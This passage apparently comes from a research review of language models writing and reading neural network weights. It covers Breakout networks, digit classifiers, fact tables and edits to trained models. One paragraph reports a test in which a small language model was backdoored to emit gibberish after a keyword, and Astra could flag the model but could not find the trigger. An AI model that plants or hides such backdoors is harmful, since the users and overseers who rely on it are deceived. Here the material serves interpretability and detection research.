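| Game | Written, original | Written, replication | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
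|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 457 | 16 | 25 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 6 | 89 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 | 26 | 55 |

The three Breakout networks in the replication scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did just as well on two new versions of the game, one mirrored and one upside down, so it wasn't reproducing a known network. The networks for these versions averaged 515, while the network for standard Breakout scored almost nothing on either.

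The large lead over PPO on Breakout is weak evidence about training in general. Goworek and colleagues point out that the PPO baseline is probably weak, since other researchers scored 679 on MinAtar Breakout with a well-tuned version, although they may have measured it differently. On Seaquest, even the original PPO network beat the written one after 500 million steps.

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, describes what Astra did as compilation. Astra first designed a strategy of working out where the ball will land and moving the paddle there, and then translated it into weights. Maier notes that an obvious comparison was missing, the same strategy in ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues made that comparison by also asking the models for Python programs. Every model's programs scored higher than its networks. Claude Opus 5, released a few months before Astra, already wrote a Breakout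 program that scored 580, but its network scored only about 31. So models could devise good strategies before they could turn them into weights.

Other critics agree. Kundu repeated the experiments on different control tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 and found that every written network implements a textbook controller. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) points out that we already knew simple programs can be expressed as networks. He compares writing weights to writing machine code, which is impressive but usually worse than writing source code and compiling it. On this view, Astra's networks, like Tracr's and those in *Spec2Weights*, show what weights can do when someone already has the program.

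### Written and trained weights side by side

Written networks look very different from trained ones. Goworek and colleagues compared two written Breakout networks with one trained by PPO:

| | Written by Astra | Written by Opus 5.5 | Trained by PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 4% | 6% | Nearly all |
| Median size of these weights | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | 108 | Below 9 |

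In the network from the original post, 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. The network that Goworek and colleagues analyzed uses no information about the bricks. Two units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer compares this column with the position of the paddle, and its weights are so large that its units are either fully on or fully off.

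This design is simple enough to translate back into code. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's network and the game's source code to Astra and to Opus 5.5 in separate sessions. The models could analyse the weights in Python but were not allowed to run the network. Both wrote programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also translated weaker written networks exactly, including their mistakes. Even without information about the game, they wrote programs that matched the outputs of Astra's network in every board situation.

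Nothing comparable has happened with the trained networks. Astra and Opus 5.5 could name the game that a trained network plays, but much of the evidence is easy to see in the first layer. That layer has a separate weight for each type of object on each square of the board, and Goedecke showed that three lines of Python turn these weights into a picture of the board. The weights for squares where an object never appears stay at their small starting values, as the weights for unseen centuries did in the calendar network, so a row of larger weights along the bottom shows where Breakout's paddle moves.

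To see whether models could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games. In one, a version of Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in every run, but thought the player catches moles by stepping on them. In another, the player is an asteroid that has to dodge shots from a spaceship, and Astra never noticed that the ship was firing. Astra had no tools in these tests, so the comparison with the translated networks isn't entirely fair. Still, it missed basic facts about how the trained networks play, although it had fully explained a written one.

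Astra also struggled with small language models. Goworek and colleagues trained one to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. By reading the weights, Astra picked this model out of a pair in all ten attempts, but it never found the keyword or described the behaviour. When they instead added the behaviour to a finished model by further training, Astra chose correctly in only seven of ten attempts, which could easily be luck.

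A method that explains written networks perfectly may therefore explain very little about trained ones. Goworek and colleagues suggest that language models could provide a wide range of test cases if they learn to write weights that look more like trained ones.

### When nobody can write the program

Breakout is an easy game to write a program for. Recognizing handwritten digits is different, because people can do it without being able to say which combinations of pixels make a 9. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a digit classifier without seeing any images:

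| Classifier | Test images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Written by Astra, average of three | 49.6% |
| Nearest average image | 82.0% |
| Same architecture, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

In the first layer, Astra put detectors for strokes, loops and ink in different regions. The second layer compared their outputs with several imagined ways of drawing each digit. The networks recognized most zeros and ones, but only 17% to 23% of the nines.

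The middle row shows that some of the gap comes from the lack of data, not from setting weights without training. To find the nearest average image, we can give each digit k the score

μₖ·x − ½‖μₖ‖²

where x is the image and μₖ is the average image of that digit. This is a single layer of weights with a bias, so it is itself a network whose weights come from a formula. Williams and Zhao's formula did about as well, with 82.9%. Astra's networks fell short of this by about 32 percentage points because Astra had only a general idea of what digits look like. The remaining 15 points are the advantage of training over a simple formula that uses the same data.

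This limits the use of written networks as test cases. Interpretability researchers most need help with networks that perform tasks nobody can program, and those tasks have no program to compile. But this was only one such task, and future models may be better at turning vague knowledge into weights.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, found that models can do better when the missing program is mostly a collection of facts. They gave three language models ten example questions and asked them to write networks that answer school science questions with four options. When they could choose the architecture, all three models built a table of facts and a procedure for looking them up. One row, for instance, states that hollow bones make birds light enough to fly. The best of these networks answered 54.4% of the test questions correctly. Small networks trained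 from random weights on 3,358 questions reached at most 32.7%, but a language model already trained on large amounts of text reached 82.1% after training on the same questions.

The fact tables are even less like trained networks than Astra's Breakout network is. Deleting a line changed only about one answer out of 3,530, so researchers can trace most answers to particular facts. When Opus 5.5 wrote the same facts into a transformer instead, the transformer did worse than a keyword search through the sentences. Ok and Lee attribute this to interference between facts that share weights. Trained transformers also store their knowledge in shared weights, so a fact table avoids the problem that makes trained networks hard to read.

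### Replacing part of a trained network

A construction can also test an explanation of an existing network. Researchers replace the learned weights in one part of the network with weights they write according to their explanation, then check whether the rest of the network still works. Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021) with an image classifier's curve detectors, which are units that respond to curved lines at particular angles. The classifier performs worse without these units, and replacements with hand-set weights restored some of the lost performance.

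Replacing a trained network's curve detectors with constructed ones is a harder test than building a curve detector that works on its own, because the later layers learned to rely on the originals. If those layers can use the replacements, the explanation has captured something the trained network uses. To judge how much, we need to compare the network's accuracy with its accuracy when the original detectors are intact and when they are removed, because a classifier that hardly needs its curve detectors would do well with almost any replacement.

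Even full recovery wouldn't show that the hand-set weights match the learned ones. The most common type of trained XOR network has different units from the hand-built one, but swapping them would still give all four correct answers. The test also doesn't check the parts that the researchers left in place. Incomplete recovery is hard to interpret too, because the explanation might be slightly wrong everywhere or leave out a second function of the detectors.

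Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of a network for modular addition with an idealized version of the algorithm they had found in it, and this could improve the network's performance. Lindner and colleagues consider this strong evidence for Nanda and colleagues' explanation of the network. The improvement also means that the replacement wasn't an exact copy of the learned parts, which apparently contained the algorithm along with some noise, as in Liu and Lu's experiments. Researchers need a direct comparison, such as Tian's factorization test, to find out whether the weights themselves match.

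A gain in performance can reveal little about the mechanism, as two repairs of the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B show. The model often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Takehi and colleagues had Astra look for the cause, and it subtracted one pattern from the weights of two layers, raising the model's score on a set of 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Kundu gave the same task to Opus 5.5, which left the inner layers unchanged and adjusted the output, partly by changing how readily the model writes "Wait" or ends its reasoning. The score rose from 6.7% to 58.1%. Both edits reduced the repetition, so we can't tell from either score where in the network it arises. Honnibal (2026) also points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra could use Python in the Qwen experiment but not in the game experiments.

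Constructed parts can work inside a trained network without explaining anything about it. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent add attention heads and feedforward units to two small language models. The new parts multiply numbers of up to 20 digits, although the agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 6 digits. They got every test problem right at the lengths the agent hadn't tried, while small add-ons trained on the same practice problems got at most 2.1% right. The new parts output exactly zero on unrelated text, and the original weights are unchanged. Because the added weights follow the agent's design, they don't show anything about how the original networks handle numbers.
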